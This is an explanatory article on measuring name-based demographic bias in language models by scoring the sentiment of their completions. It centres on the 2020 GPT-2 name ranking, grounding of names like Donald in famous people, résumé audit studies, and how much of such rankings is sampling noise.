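# Measuring demographic bias in language models through the sentiment of their completions for given names

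## What a name-completion test is and where it came from

A name-completion test measures whether a language model writes more negatively about people with some names than about people with others. A language model is a program that uses patterns in a large body of text to compute what text is likely to come next. The researcher gives the model a stub (an unfinished sentence containing a given name, such as "Donald is a") and collects many completions, which are the texts the model writes after the stub. A second program, the sentiment scorer, gives each completion a number for how negative it is. The researcher averages these numbers for each name, or for each set of names common in a demographic group, and compares the averages.

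Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord ran the test in this form in *You are grounded!* (2020), using GPT-2 (released by OpenAI in 2019) and several other models from that period. The models that wrote the completions were base models, trained only to continue text. Most people now use chat models, which developers train further to follow instructions and converse, so the GPT-2 figures describe an earlier generation of models.

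### How a model continues a sentence

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. A separate rule, the decoding method, picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The probability of a whole text is the product of the steps:

$$P(x_1 \dots x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid x_1 \dots x_{i-1})$$

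The simplest rule is to take the most probable token every time. This produces the same completion for the same stub on every run, so a name test gets only one text per name. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) found that searching for highly probable continuations also sent GPT-2 into loops; one sample repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. Drawing tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities made the text drift into gibberish, because tens of thousands of individually unlikely tokens are together drawn fairly often. Most name tests therefore sample at random, but from a distribution that the researcher has reshaped or truncated.

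Temperature reshapes it. The model first gives each token $l$ a raw score $u_l$, and the temperature $t$ divides these scores before they become probabilities:

$$p_l = \frac{\exp(u_l/t)}{\sum_{j}\exp(u_j/t)}$$

A temperature below 1 shifts probability toward the likelier tokens, and one above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so it keeps more tokens when the model's prediction is spread out than when it is concentrated.

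In this invented example, only five tokens can follow "[NAME] is a". The table shows the probability of each token as a rounded percentage.

| Next token | Unchanged | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Top-k, k = 2 | Nucleus, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 40 | 58 | 30 | 62 | 42 |
| writer | 25 | 23 | 24 | 38 | 26 |
| teacher | 20 | 15 | 21 | 0 | 21 |
| thief | 10 | 4 | 15 | 0 | 11 |
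| river | 5 | 1 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

The model is the same in every column, but the chance of "thief" ranges from 0 to 15 per cent. A strong preference persists despite randomness, however. In an experiment in *B-score* (2025), the chat model GPT-4o gave the same digit every time at temperature 0 and still answered 7 about 40 per cent of the time at temperature 1.5.

Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness*, measured how much these settings affect bias. They had GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, an open model of similar design, write 100 texts per prompt at each setting. Many of the prompts named a group outright ("The gay person was known for") instead of using a given name. More varied sampling produced more negative text. For prompts about Asian people, the share of GPT-2 texts with negative regard (those that present the person unfavourably)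 ranged from 16.5 to 36.8 per cent across values of k. Raising the temperature increased the share from 15.6 to 28.1 per cent for women and from 26.6 to 32.9 per cent for men. The gap between the sexes shrank from 11 points to about 5 only because the share rose faster for women. GPT-2 also favoured Christians over Muslims at low values of p, but this reversed above roughly 0.65.

Testers also choose how long the completions are, and this can change the result. In *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022) found that GPT-2's texts from prompts about women were 1.07 times as toxic as those from prompts about men at ten tokens, and 1.43 times as toxic at fifty. The ratio for sentiment barely changed with length. At ten tokens, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 reversed which sex got the more toxic text.

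Shwartz and colleagues, by contrast, repeated their name test with shorter and longer completions and with top-k sampling, and described the results as highly consistent. Both findings can be true, because a very large difference for one famous name may well persist under a change of settings that would erase or reverse a small difference between groups. Either way, results from studies that used different settings cannot be used to compare two models, and a score is hard to interpret without its decoding settings.

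### The test in five steps

1. The researcher chooses names. Shwartz and colleagues took the most frequent male and female names in the United States and added the first names of people prominent in the news.
2. Each name goes into the same stub. Replacing one name by another and leaving everything else alone is a name swap, or counterfactual substitution.
3. The model writes several completions per name. Shwartz and colleagues sampled 50, each up to 150 tokens long, with nucleus sampling at p = 0.9.
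4. A sentiment scorer rates each completion. Scorers have faults of their own, which can pass for faults of the model.
5. The researcher averages the ratings for each name and compares the averages.

If $s(c_i)$ is the negative-sentiment score of completion $c_i$, and a name has $m$ completions, its negativity score is

$$N = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s(c_i)$$

Sorting names by this number gives a name ranking. Averaging it over two sets of names and subtracting gives a group gap.

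Here is the procedure in miniature, with invented names, completions and scores. The scores run from 0 (not negative) to 1 (very negative).

| Stub | Completion | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Tavrin is a | carpenter who lives near the harbour. | 0.10 |
| Tavrin is a | liar who cheated his business partners. | 0.92 |
| Tavrin is a | member of the town council. | 0.12 |
| Olsette is a | nurse at the county hospital. | 0.08 |
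| Olsette is a | gifted pianist whose pupils adore her. | 0.03 |
| Olsette is a | widow who lost her house in a fire. | 0.85 |

Tavrin's negativity score is 0.38 and Olsette's is 0.32, so Tavrin ranks as the more negative name. However, four fifths of Tavrin's total comes from one sentence about a liar, which might not have appeared in another sample. Collecting more completions would reduce the influence of any single sentence, but it would not fix the scoring of the sentence about a widow, which is sad rather than critical of her.

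An's (2025) dissertation, *Uncovering, Understanding, and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models*, bases the case for equal scores for the two names on counterfactual fairness, the principle that a decision should stay the same if only a sensitive attribute of the person were different. A model given "Nichelle is cautious about who she speaks to" should describe Nichelle's personality just as it would describe Nancy's. The principle applies only where the name adds nothing to the meaning of the sentence. That is open to dispute in "Donald is a", since a reader might reasonably suppose that the sentence is about a particular Donald. An also gives practical reasons for the method, which are that swapping names produces any number of test cases without writing each one by hand, and that open-ended output can expose a bias that the designer of a fixed questionnaire did not anticipate.

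### From employers to software

Economists used names to stand for demographic groups well before anyone tried this with a language model. Earlier studies of hiring discrimination had sent matched pairs of actors, one White and one from a minority, to apply for the same jobs. But two actors always differ in more than race, and they know what the study is for. Researchers can avoid both problems by sending employers résumés from fictitious applicants whose names suggest their race.

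For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002. They usually sent four per advertisement, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly gave one résumé in each pair a distinctively African-American name. They chose names that were much more frequent in one racial group than in the other in Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979. They then asked 30 people in Chicago about each name and discarded those that did not suggest the expected race. Maurice and Jerome, for instance, were much more common among Black babies, but many respondents did not associate them with Black people.

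Employers called back 9.65 per cent of the 2,435 résumés with White names and 6.45 per cent of the 2,435 with African-American names. The difference of 3.2 percentage points was about as large as the effect of eight more years of work experience. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate by 2.3 points for White names and by only 0.5 points for African-American names, and the smaller increase could be due to chance.

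Because the names were assigned at random, nothing else on the résumés can account for the gap. Bertrand and Mullainathan conceded, however, that some employers may have missed the racial signal, and that people with distinctive names might not represent African-Americans in general. They also warned against drawing conclusions from single names. Brad's callback rate was 15.9 per cent and Todd's was 5.9, but with only about 70 résumés per male name, chance alone could have produced such a spread. The African-American female names had about 200 résumés each, and their callback rates ranged from 2.2 per cent for Aisha to 9.6 for Ebony. A formal test rejected the hypothesis that all the names in this group had the same callback rate, but did not reject it for the other three groups. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, later sent more than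 83,000 applications to 108 large companies and found a gap of 2.1 percentage points, with wide differences between companies.

Sweeney (2013), in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, applied the method to software. A web search for a person's full name could bring up an advertisement from a seller of public records, worded either neutrally or to suggest that the person had been arrested. Sweeney took first names from the résumé study and from a list based on California birth records, found real people with those names, and searched for 2,184 full names on two websites. Names given mainly to Black babies, such as DeShawn and Jermaine, drew arrest advertisements in 81 to 86 per cent of searches on one site and 92 to 95 per cent on the other. The figures for names given mainly to White babies, such as Jill and Emma, were 23 to 29 per cent and 0 to 60 per cent. Dustin, also a mostly White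 name, was an exception, at 81 and 100 per cent. The advertiser said it had supplied the same wording for groups of last names, regardless of first name. Sweeney could not determine whether the advertiser, Google's system or the people clicking had caused the disparity.

Audits of language models are cheap enough to repeat on every new release, and the results have changed. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked fourteen models to accept or reject applicants for a telephone interview, using 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 points. None of the later models significantly favoured White names; nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and the rest showed no clear gap. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested hiring, lending and medical triage. According to the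 summary in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), none of their 36 planned comparisons held up after correction for multiple testing, and asking for ratings instead of rankings shifted the results about as much as the demographic differences did.

All these audits record a decision or an event, such as a callback, an advertisement, or a yes-or-no answer. A name-completion test uses the same names and logic but records only the tone of the model's text.

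### Three things the score might mean

A difference in negativity scores can support three separate claims, each involving a different harm. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) sets out the scholar Kate Crawford's commonly used distinction between allocational and representational harm. Allocational harm is the unfair distribution of opportunities or resources, such as refusing someone a service. Representational harm is in how a system portrays a group, for example by stereotyping or denigrating it.

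The narrowest claim, and the one Shwartz and colleagues investigated, is that a model treats individual names unequally. They found politicians' first names among the most negative, and they expressly set aside bias based on perceived race or gender. The people at risk are those who share a name with someone the news covers harshly, whatever group they belong to. Shwartz and colleagues imagined a screening program that rejects a job applicant called Donald because of the sentiment attached to the name. That would be an unfair allocational harm to one person even if the average scores for men and women, or for Black and White names, were identical.

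Testing whether a model treats groups unequally requires many names from each group, so that the history of any one name does not determine the result. A high score for Donald is therefore not evidence of unequal treatment. If a model regularly writes worse things about people with names common among Black Americans, the harm is representational, because readers see a demeaning picture of the group. The harm becomes allocational only when someone uses the model's output to hire, lend or ration care, and completions alone cannot establish allocational harm.

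The remaining claim is about the training text. Here the score is used to study what people have written, much as earlier researchers used word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers based on the words that appear near them. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) reports that European-American and African-American names were both closer to positive than to negative emotion words, and that this tendency was stronger for European-American names. Such an association in a corpus does not by itself deny anyone a job, though it may reflect past mistreatment. *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings* (2019) attributes the risk to later applications that pass such associations on.

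Even as a measure of bias in the training text, a name-completion test can mislead. *Regional Negative Bias in Word Embeddings Predicts Racial Animus* (2022) found that negative associations with Black names in regional text correlated with racial animus, but that the relative frequency of Black names in that text explained all of the correlations. The apparent hostility in the wording could therefore be an effect of how rarely the names appeared. Completions reflect the training text less directly than embeddings do, because the decoding settings and the sentiment scorer also affect the score.

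## Ranking given names by how negative their completions are

Shwartz and colleagues presented their study in November 2020 at EMNLP, a major conference on language technology. They studied whether a model treats "Donald" as a name that any man might have or as a reference to one particular man. The negativity ranking was one of four experiments on that question. The other three tested which surname a model puts after a given name, whether a classifier can identify the given name that began a completion, and whether changing a name changes a model's answers to questions.

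### Building the ranking

Shwartz and colleagues started with the 100 most frequent male and 100 most frequent female given names in the United States, then added the given names of the people US news media discussed most in 2018, such as Bernie Sanders, Mitch McConnell and Meghan Markle. Many other people in the news, including John McCain and Elizabeth Warren, had given names that were already on the list. The full list has roughly 220 names, and about a fifth of them belong to someone in the 2018 news.

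The eight models were GPT, four sizes of GPT-2, TransformerXL, and two sizes of XLNet. GPT was trained mainly on fiction, TransformerXL on Wikipedia, and GPT-2 and XLNet on web text. Each model completed the stub "[NAME] is a" 50 times per name, producing about 11,000 texts.

The sentiment scorer came from AllenNLP, a software library from the Allen Institute for AI, where all three researchers worked. It was trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film-review sentences that people rated by how positive or negative they are. In the name test, however, it rated passages of up to 150 tokens, many about politics. A scorer can also rate the same text differently depending on the names in it.

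Besides each model's ten highest negativity scores, Shwartz and colleagues published the mean $\bar N$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the scores over all the names. From those one can work out how far a name $x$ with score $N(x)$ stands out from the rest:

$$z(x) = \frac{N(x) - \bar N}{\sigma}$$

This number is useful because the eight models differ greatly in how negative their text is overall.

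### Which names came out on top

In GPT2-small, the smallest GPT-2 model, Bernie had a negativity score of 0.619, Donald 0.591, Ryan 0.560 and Hillary 0.547. The mean across names was 0.339 and the standard deviation 0.073, so Bernie was 3.8 standard deviations above the mean and Hillary 2.8. The table gives the three most negative names for every model.

| Model | Main training text | Most negative names | Mean | Standard deviation | $z$ of top name |
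|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | Fiction | Noah 0.808, John 0.802, Keith 0.800 | 0.687 | 0.052 | 2.3 |
| GPT2-small | Web | Bernie 0.619, Donald 0.591, Ryan 0.560 | 0.339 | 0.073 | 3.8 |
| GPT2-medium | Web | Donald 0.629, Bernie 0.565, Jerry 0.559 | 0.350 | 0.079 | 3.5 |
| GPT2-large | Web | Bernie 0.556, Hillary 0.537, Johnny 0.505 | 0.328 | 0.067 | 3.4 |
| GPT2-XL | Web | Alice 0.620, Donald 0.546, Chuck 0.526 | 0.331 | 0.077 | 3.8 |
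| TransformerXL | Wikipedia | Sean 0.526, Mitch 0.525, Jack 0.512 | 0.385 | 0.055 | 2.6 |
| XLNet-base | Web | Judy 0.382, Albert 0.375, Johnny 0.370 | 0.236 | 0.053 | 2.8 |
| XLNet-large | Web | Kyle 0.324, Rudy 0.318, Johnny 0.318 | 0.149 | 0.049 | 3.6 |

A score of 0.6 would be extreme in GPT-2 but below average in GPT, so raw scores can only be compared within a model. GPT's completions were the most negative, but they were about equally negative for every name. If the scores of about 220 names followed a bell curve, the highest would be about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean by chance. The top names in GPT, TransformerXL and XLNet-base are no further above the mean than that.

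Names of people in the news fill 23 of the 40 places in the top tens of the four GPT-2 models, though they make up only a fifth of the list. In the other four models they fill 8 of 40, as would be expected from a random draw. Most of the 23 places go to politicians' names: Donald, Hillary, Bernie, Barack, Bill, Chuck, Marco and Rudy.

Training text can't be the whole reason, because XLNet also learned from the web and its top tens contain few politicians. The models also differ in size and design, and Shwartz and colleagues didn't train the same design on different kinds of text to isolate the effect of the text.

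Some names with high scores don't match any famous person on the list. Alice leads the GPT2-XL ranking, well ahead of Donald, and comes fourth in GPT2-large and fifth in XLNet-base. Johnny is in the top ten for five of the eight models. Shwartz and colleagues don't explain either result. Ryan's high score may come from text about Paul Ryan, who was Speaker of the House until January 2019, since newspapers usually call politicians by their surnames.

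The scores for the most positive names varied little, and Shwartz and colleagues conjectured that a model typically writes neutral text about a person it has no information on. If so, the ranking mostly separates a few names with a negative history from a large and fairly uniform group of other names. Much of the order within that group may not hold in a second sample.

### Grounding: one famous Donald

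Shwartz and colleagues attribute the GPT-2 results to grounding, a model's tendency to treat a given name on its own as a reference to one famous person. On this account, GPT2-small's completions of "Donald is a" are negative because the model continues the sentence the way web pages continued sentences about Donald Trump. The name itself need not have any negative association. They cite earlier evidence that frequently discussed people, such as politicians, affect how models represent everyone who shares their given name.

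They first tested this by looking at the next word. They prompted GPT2-XL with a given name alone, then with the same name at the end of a phrase from a news report, a phrase about a new biography, and an introduction to a best friend. The table shows the most probable next word for the first three prompts, with its probability in per cent. Where the most probable word was an initial, the surname that followed is in brackets.

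| Given name | Name alone | News report | Biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald | Trump 70.8 | Trump 99.0 | Trump 93.2 |
| Hillary | Clinton 80.9 | Clinton 91.6 | Clinton 82.9 |
| Bernie | Sanders 66.8 | Sanders 95.9 | Sanders 84.8 |
| Marco | Rubio 15.2 | Rubio 98.1 | Polo 68.4 |
| Benjamin | Netanyahu 10.8 | Netanyahu 78.9 | Franklin 61.3 |
| Robert | B. (Reich) 2.1 | Mueller 82.2 | F. (Kennedy) 13.5 |
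| Richard | B. (Spencer) 2.1 | Nixon 17.3 | Nixon 76.8 |
| Elizabeth | a comma 4.7 | Warren 90.1 | Taylor 17.1 |

A famous surname is a reasonable continuation when a given name follows "A new report from CNN says that", but much less so when it follows "I want to introduce you to my best friend". Even with the second prompt, the probability of "Trump" after "Donald" was 34.1 per cent, of "Clinton" after "Hillary" 46.5 per cent, and of "Sanders" after "Bernie" 24.9 per cent. Shwartz and colleagues consider these figures a lower bound on grounding, since a text can be about Hillary Clinton without the word "Clinton" coming next. They were also troubled that the most likely continuation of "Richard" alone led to Richard B. Spencer, a white supremacist.

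Media attention alone doesn't ground a name. Robert Mueller had 322,466 mentions in the 2018 news count and Hillary Clinton had 373,952, yet "Robert" by itself suggested nobody in particular. Robert was the third most common male name in the 1990 census, while Hillary ranked 788th among female names. Grounding seems to depend on what share of a name's mentions in the training text refer to the same person. If so, a rare name needs only one notorious bearer to become grounded, while a common name like Donald, which ranked 15th, needs someone as heavily covered as Trump.

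The surname test is limited because it measures what comes directly after the name, while in the ranking experiment the words "is a" come between the name and the completion. The second test used the actual completions. For every pair of names of the same sex, Shwartz and colleagues removed the name from each text and trained a classifier to decide from the remaining words which of the two names the text had started with. They averaged each name's results into an $F_1$ score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect and guessing between two equally frequent names gives about 0.5.

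For GPT2-XL, a simple word-based classifier scored 0.549 on the average name, barely better than guessing. It scored 0.966 on Bernie, 0.922 on Donald, 0.869 on Hillary and 0.832 on Barack. The texts the model wrote after "Bernie is a" were so distinctive that the classifier could nearly always pick them out. In GPT, which was trained on fiction, the top name was Philip at 0.739, and no politician scored close to the GPT-2 figures.

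A name can also be recognisable because it has another meaning. Virginia scored 0.767 in GPT2-XL and Irma 0.739, presumably because one is a state and the other was a much-reported hurricane. Completions that make a name easy to recognise need not be negative. Bernie is the most recognisable name in GPT2-XL but isn't among that model's ten most negative names, although it ranks first or second for negativity in the three smaller GPT-2 models. Grounding would explain what a completion is about, but how harsh it is depends on what people wrote about that person.

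The sample completions show grounding directly, but they are extreme cases, because Shwartz and colleagues printed only the most negative GPT2-small text for each of three politicians. The completion of "Hillary is a" attacks a candidate as reckless and corrupt, and mentions Russia, WikiLeaks and the Democratic National Committee. The text for Donald begins with "dangerous ideologue" and goes on to Trump's quarrel with the courts.

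The Bernie text opens with a progressive who favours a $15 minimum wage, then moves on to a Trump rally and Trump's description of immigrants as rapists. Everything unpleasant in it concerns Trump, but the scorer rates the whole text and the rating counts toward Bernie's average. Bernie may therefore rank first in GPT2-small partly because of the other people and events that appear alongside the name in political news.

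The surnames, the classifier and the sample texts are good evidence that GPT-2 grounded these names, but weaker evidence that grounding caused the negative scores. A direct test would compare the Donald completions that are recognisably about Trump with those that aren't, or use a stub that rules Trump out, such as one about a neighbour's ten-year-old son. Shwartz and colleagues report neither test. Still, the surplus of politicians in all four GPT-2 rankings would be hard to explain in any other way.

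### Swapping names in questions

Negative text about Donald might matter little if names didn't affect how models do other tasks. To test this, Shwartz and colleagues wrote 26 short templates, each with two people and a question about them. In one, the first person is good with technology, the second is a Luddite, and the question is who is more likely to use a personal server for email. They filled the templates with pairs of names of the same sex, then swapped the names. A flip is a swap that changes the outcome.

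The experiment used several versions of XLNet and of RoBERTa, a model that developers of the time typically used for classification, not for writing text. Some versions had additional training on SQuAD, where the answer to each question is a stretch of a given passage, and others on Winogrande, where the model chooses which of two candidates fills a blank. A few had earlier training on RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions from English exams for Chinese school pupils. All figures are percentages.

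| Model | Score on its own task | Correct on the name templates | Flips | Flips on the five worst templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base, SQuAD | 91.2 | 49.6 | 15.7 | 51.0 |
| RoBERTa-large, SQuAD | 94.4 | 82.2 | 9.8 | 31.2 |
| RoBERTa-large, RACE then SQuAD | 94.4 | 87.9 | 7.7 | 33.8 |
| XLNet-base, SQuAD | 90.3 | 54.5 | 7.3 | 24.3 |
| XLNet-large, SQuAD | 93.4 | 82.9 | 14.8 | 54.4 |
| RoBERTa-large, Winogrande | 79.3 | 90.5 | 2.5 | 12.7 |
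| RoBERTa-large, RACE then Winogrande | 81.5 | 96.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

A model could do very well on SQuAD and still change its answer on half of the trials with the worst templates. For RoBERTa-large, pairs that included Hillary flipped 34.6 per cent of the time, compared with 9.8 per cent overall. One reason may be the email question, since Hillary Clinton's private email server was among the most reported stories of the 2016 election. Passages that don't allude to a famous person's history may produce fewer flips.

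Names had almost no effect on the Winogrande models. Shwartz and colleagues speculated that the Winogrande training examples, which use many names without referring to specific people, had removed the associations. They also took the RACE results as a hopeful sign that further training on different text makes a model less sensitive to names. The improvement is clear for Winogrande, from 2.5 per cent to 0.2. It is modest for SQuAD, and on the five worst templates the flips rose slightly, from 31.2 to 33.8 per cent, although Hillary's rate fell by half, to 17.1 per cent. These results all concern answers to questions, and Shwartz and colleagues did not test whether further training makes a model's text about Donald or Hillary less negative.

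The flips also don't show that names with negative completions get worse treatment. XLNet is the only model family tested in both experiments. The five names that caused the most flips in XLNet-base were Dianne, Donald, Meghan, Irma and Mary, and none of them is among its ten most negative names. The two lists for XLNet-large don't overlap either. Emily and Irma caused the most flips, while Kyle and Rudy had the most negative completions. A model's answers can evidently depend on a name for reasons that a negativity score doesn't measure.

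### Lakisha, and what the study can say about race

Shwartz and colleagues set aside bias by perceived race or gender and tested only English. They cautioned that their list of frequent names over-represents stereotypically White and Western names and that their lists of prominent people include more men than women. They thought it equally important to study how models treat very uncommon names, since any harm there would fall mostly on minorities.

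The appendix contains evidence about race that the text never discusses. It repeats the ranking with completions of 75 and 300 tokens, and with top-k sampling at 150 tokens. Fourteen names in those rankings are missing from the paper's name list, and all of them come from Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2004 résumé audit. The audit used ten as African-American names (Darnell, Jermaine, Kareem, Lakisha, Latoya, Leroy, Rasheed, Tanisha, Tremayne and Tyrone) and four as White names (Brendan, Carrie, Jay and Meredith). Shwartz and colleagues very probably added all 36 of the audit's names for these runs.

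Here are some of the places that the African-American names took.

| Name | Model | Completions | Rank | Score | Model's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakisha | TransformerXL | 300 tokens | 1 | 0.325 | 0.102 |
| Lakisha | TransformerXL | 75 tokens | 1 | 0.294 | 0.088 |
| Lakisha | TransformerXL | 150 tokens, top-k | 6 | 0.184 | 0.104 |
| Leroy | GPT | 300 tokens | 1 | 0.905 | 0.822 |
| Darnell | GPT | 150 tokens, top-k | 1 | 0.829 | 0.687 |
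| Darnell | GPT2-large | 150 tokens, top-k | 7 | 0.412 | 0.204 |
| Kareem | GPT2-large | 75 tokens | 2 | 0.297 | 0.130 |
| Tremayne | GPT2-small | 150 tokens, top-k | 6 | 0.425 | 0.204 |
| Tremayne | XLNet-base | 300 tokens | 4 | 0.098 | 0.062 |

Lakisha's result at 300 tokens is the most extreme in the paper, at 6.0 standard deviations above TransformerXL's mean. The result at 75 tokens is 5.7 above. Bernie, the most extreme name in the main ranking, reached 3.8 standard deviations. Christian had the second-highest score at 300 tokens, 0.218, which is a third lower than Lakisha's.

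Neither the list of people in the news nor the paper's list of historical figures includes a Lakisha, so grounding is not an obvious explanation. The name may be so rare in Wikipedia that a handful of sentences determined what TransformerXL wrote after it. The completions would help settle this, but the paper prints none for Lakisha. The name is also in no other model's top ten, and with top-k sampling it was only 2.3 standard deviations above the mean.

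TransformerXL's mean score was 0.088 at 75 tokens and 0.102 at 300, so its mean at 150 tokens should be close to 0.1. In the main ranking, which uses 150 tokens, it is 0.385. XLNet-large's mean is also much higher in the main ranking, at 0.149 compared with 0.016 and 0.018 at the other two lengths. Something other than length must have changed between the two sets of runs, and the paper doesn't explain what. Lakisha's 0.325 therefore can't be compared with scores in the main table, where it would look unremarkable.

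Counting names in the appendix's top tens gives a rough idea of how strong a racial pattern could be. Three repeats for each of eight models make 24 top tens, or 240 places. The audit's 18 African-American names hold 22 of those places and its 18 White names hold 6. If all 36 names were in the runs, chance would give each set about 17, so the African-American names are somewhat over-represented and the White names clearly under-represented. However, two of the 22 places belong to Jamal, which was also on the news list because of the murdered journalist Jamal Khashoggi. The count also ignores every name ranked below the top ten, including most of the 36. The imbalance is a reason to run a proper comparison between the groups, using the average score of every name in each set.

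### Later work

The published scores are for models from 2018 and 2019 and reflect the news of those years. Nobody appears to have repeated the ranking on a newer base model, so it is unknown whether such models still write more negatively after "Donald is a", or whether politicians of the 2020s have replaced Bernie and Hillary in the ranking.

The closest recent study, *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026), uses a different task. It gave five small chat models sentences with a blank, such as one about someone who has just turned 45, and asked which of two names fitted better. Across 300,000 answers, the order of the names had the largest effect, with odds favouring the first name by between 2.5 to 1 and 22 to 1, depending on the model. The name's gender had the next largest effect, followed by its age, popularity and race. Bhetwal and colleagues concluded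 that all the models lean toward White names, but in their statistical model the effect of race is slightly in the opposite direction for two of the five. The task also doesn't measure the tone of what a model would write about a person with either name.

*Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) scored the sentiment of completions by gender and ethnic group, rather than by given name, and compared them with Wikipedia text. In Wikipedia, 4.4 per cent of the text about men was negative, compared with 2.9 per cent of the text about women. Models trained on FineWeb, a large filtered collection of web pages, tended to write more positively about every ethnic group. That fits the idea that training text sets the tone of completions, but it doesn't show whether some given names still get unusually negative or positive completions.

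Rudinger, one of the three researchers behind the original ranking, later supervised An's dissertation, which used name swaps to study hiring, occupations and romantic relationships. The dissertation found that models' treatment of a name depends partly on how many tokens, or pieces, the model splits it into. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) followed this up with three recent models and 200 pairs of names. The names in each pair were alike in race, gender, frequency and length, but one was a single token and the other was two or three. The models gave words such as "excellent" and "promising" systematically different probabilities for single-token and multi-token names. The study measured these probabilities partway through the models' computation, before they had written anything. Nayeem and Rafiei don't claim that the splitting causes the difference,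 because they could not see how often each name occurred in training.

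## How much of a name ranking is sampling noise

Every negativity score in the 2020 ranking is an average of 50 sampled texts. Another 50 texts per name would have given slightly different averages, and names with similar scores would have changed places. Shwartz and colleagues published no standard errors, so the error figures below come from applying textbook formulas to the means, spreads and top tens in their tables.

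### The error in an average of 50 texts

The standard error of a negativity score is the typical distance between that score and the average that an unlimited number of completions would give. It equals the standard deviation of the individual ratings divided by the square root of their number, $n$. The paper doesn't give the standard deviation of the individual ratings, but ratings between 0 and 1 can only vary so much. For such a rating $s$, $s^2$ is never larger than $s$, so a name whose ratings average $p$ has a variance of at most $p - p^2$. Hence

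$$SE \le \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The error reaches this ceiling only if the sentiment scorer rates every text either 0 or 1. Milder ratings bring it down.

For GPT2-small, with a mean of 0.339 and 50 completions per name, sampling noise can produce a standard deviation of at most 0.067. The published scores have a standard deviation of 0.073 across names. Sampling alone could therefore have produced nearly as wide a spread, even if the model treated every name alike. The table gives the same comparison for all eight models, and its last three columns cover the most negative name.

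| Model | Noise ceiling | Observed spread | Top score expected from noise | Actual top score | Names above the expected top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.066 | 0.052 | 0.867 | Noah 0.808 | 0 |
| GPT2-small | 0.067 | 0.073 | 0.523 | Bernie 0.619 | 4 |
| GPT2-medium | 0.067 | 0.079 | 0.535 | Donald 0.629 | 6 |
| GPT2-large | 0.066 | 0.067 | 0.511 | Bernie 0.556 | 2 |
| GPT2-XL | 0.067 | 0.077 | 0.514 | Alice 0.620 | 5 |
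| TransformerXL | 0.069 | 0.055 | 0.574 | Sean 0.526 | 0 |
| XLNet-base | 0.060 | 0.053 | 0.401 | Judy 0.382 | 0 |
| XLNet-large | 0.050 | 0.049 | 0.287 | Kyle 0.324 | 4 |

Real differences and noise add up as variances, so subtracting one from the other gives an estimate of the real part:

$$\tau^2 = \sigma^2_{\text{observed}} - SE^2$$

If the noise in GPT2-small is at its ceiling, the real spread $\tau$ between names is 0.029, and only about a sixth of the variance is real. But the noise is probably lower. GPT's scores vary less between names than they would with noise at its ceiling, so its noise can be at most 79 per cent of the ceiling. If that proportion also held for GPT2-small, $\tau$ would be 0.050 and about half of the variance would be real.

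Bernie, Donald and Hillary account for much of the spread between names in GPT2-small. Without them, the spread would fall to about 0.067, which is the ceiling for sampling noise. The published figures give no firm evidence that the model distinguishes between the other names, though they don't rule it out.

### Why the top of a long list looks extreme

An average lands 2.75 standard errors or more above its true value about three times in a thousand. In a list of about 220 names that differ only by chance, the highest average will therefore typically lie about 2.75 standard errors above the mean. In GPT2-small, that threshold is 0.52. Only Bernie, Donald, Ryan and Hillary exceed it, and Lisa is fifth with 0.519.

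This is a lenient standard, because the top score in a purely random list will often be higher than its typical value. A stricter standard limits the chance of even one false alarm in the whole list to 5 per cent. The usual way to do that is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons $k$:

$$\alpha_{\text{per name}} = \frac{\alpha}{k} = \frac{0.05}{220} \approx 0.0002$$

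A name's score then has to be at least about 3.5 standard errors above the mean, a threshold of 0.573 in GPT2-small. Only Bernie and Donald reach it in that model. In the other models, only Donald in GPT2-medium and Alice in GPT2-XL reach the threshold, so four of roughly 1,760 scores pass. Bernie in GPT2-large and Kyle in XLNet-large fall just short, and might pass if the true noise were known.

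Testing each score separately also ignores repetition across models. Hillary never passes the strict test, yet the name is in the top ten of all four GPT-2 models. Repeated high rankings are better evidence than a single high score.

### What happened when the ranking was repeated

The table shows the ranks of some names in the main GPT2-small ranking and in the three repeats from the paper's appendix. A dash means the name was not in the top ten.

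| Name | 75 tokens | 150 tokens (main run) | 300 tokens | 150 tokens, top-k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernie | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Donald | 6 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Hillary | 3 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Johnny | 2 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Brandon | 7 | – | 1 | – |
| Ryan | – | 3 | – | – |

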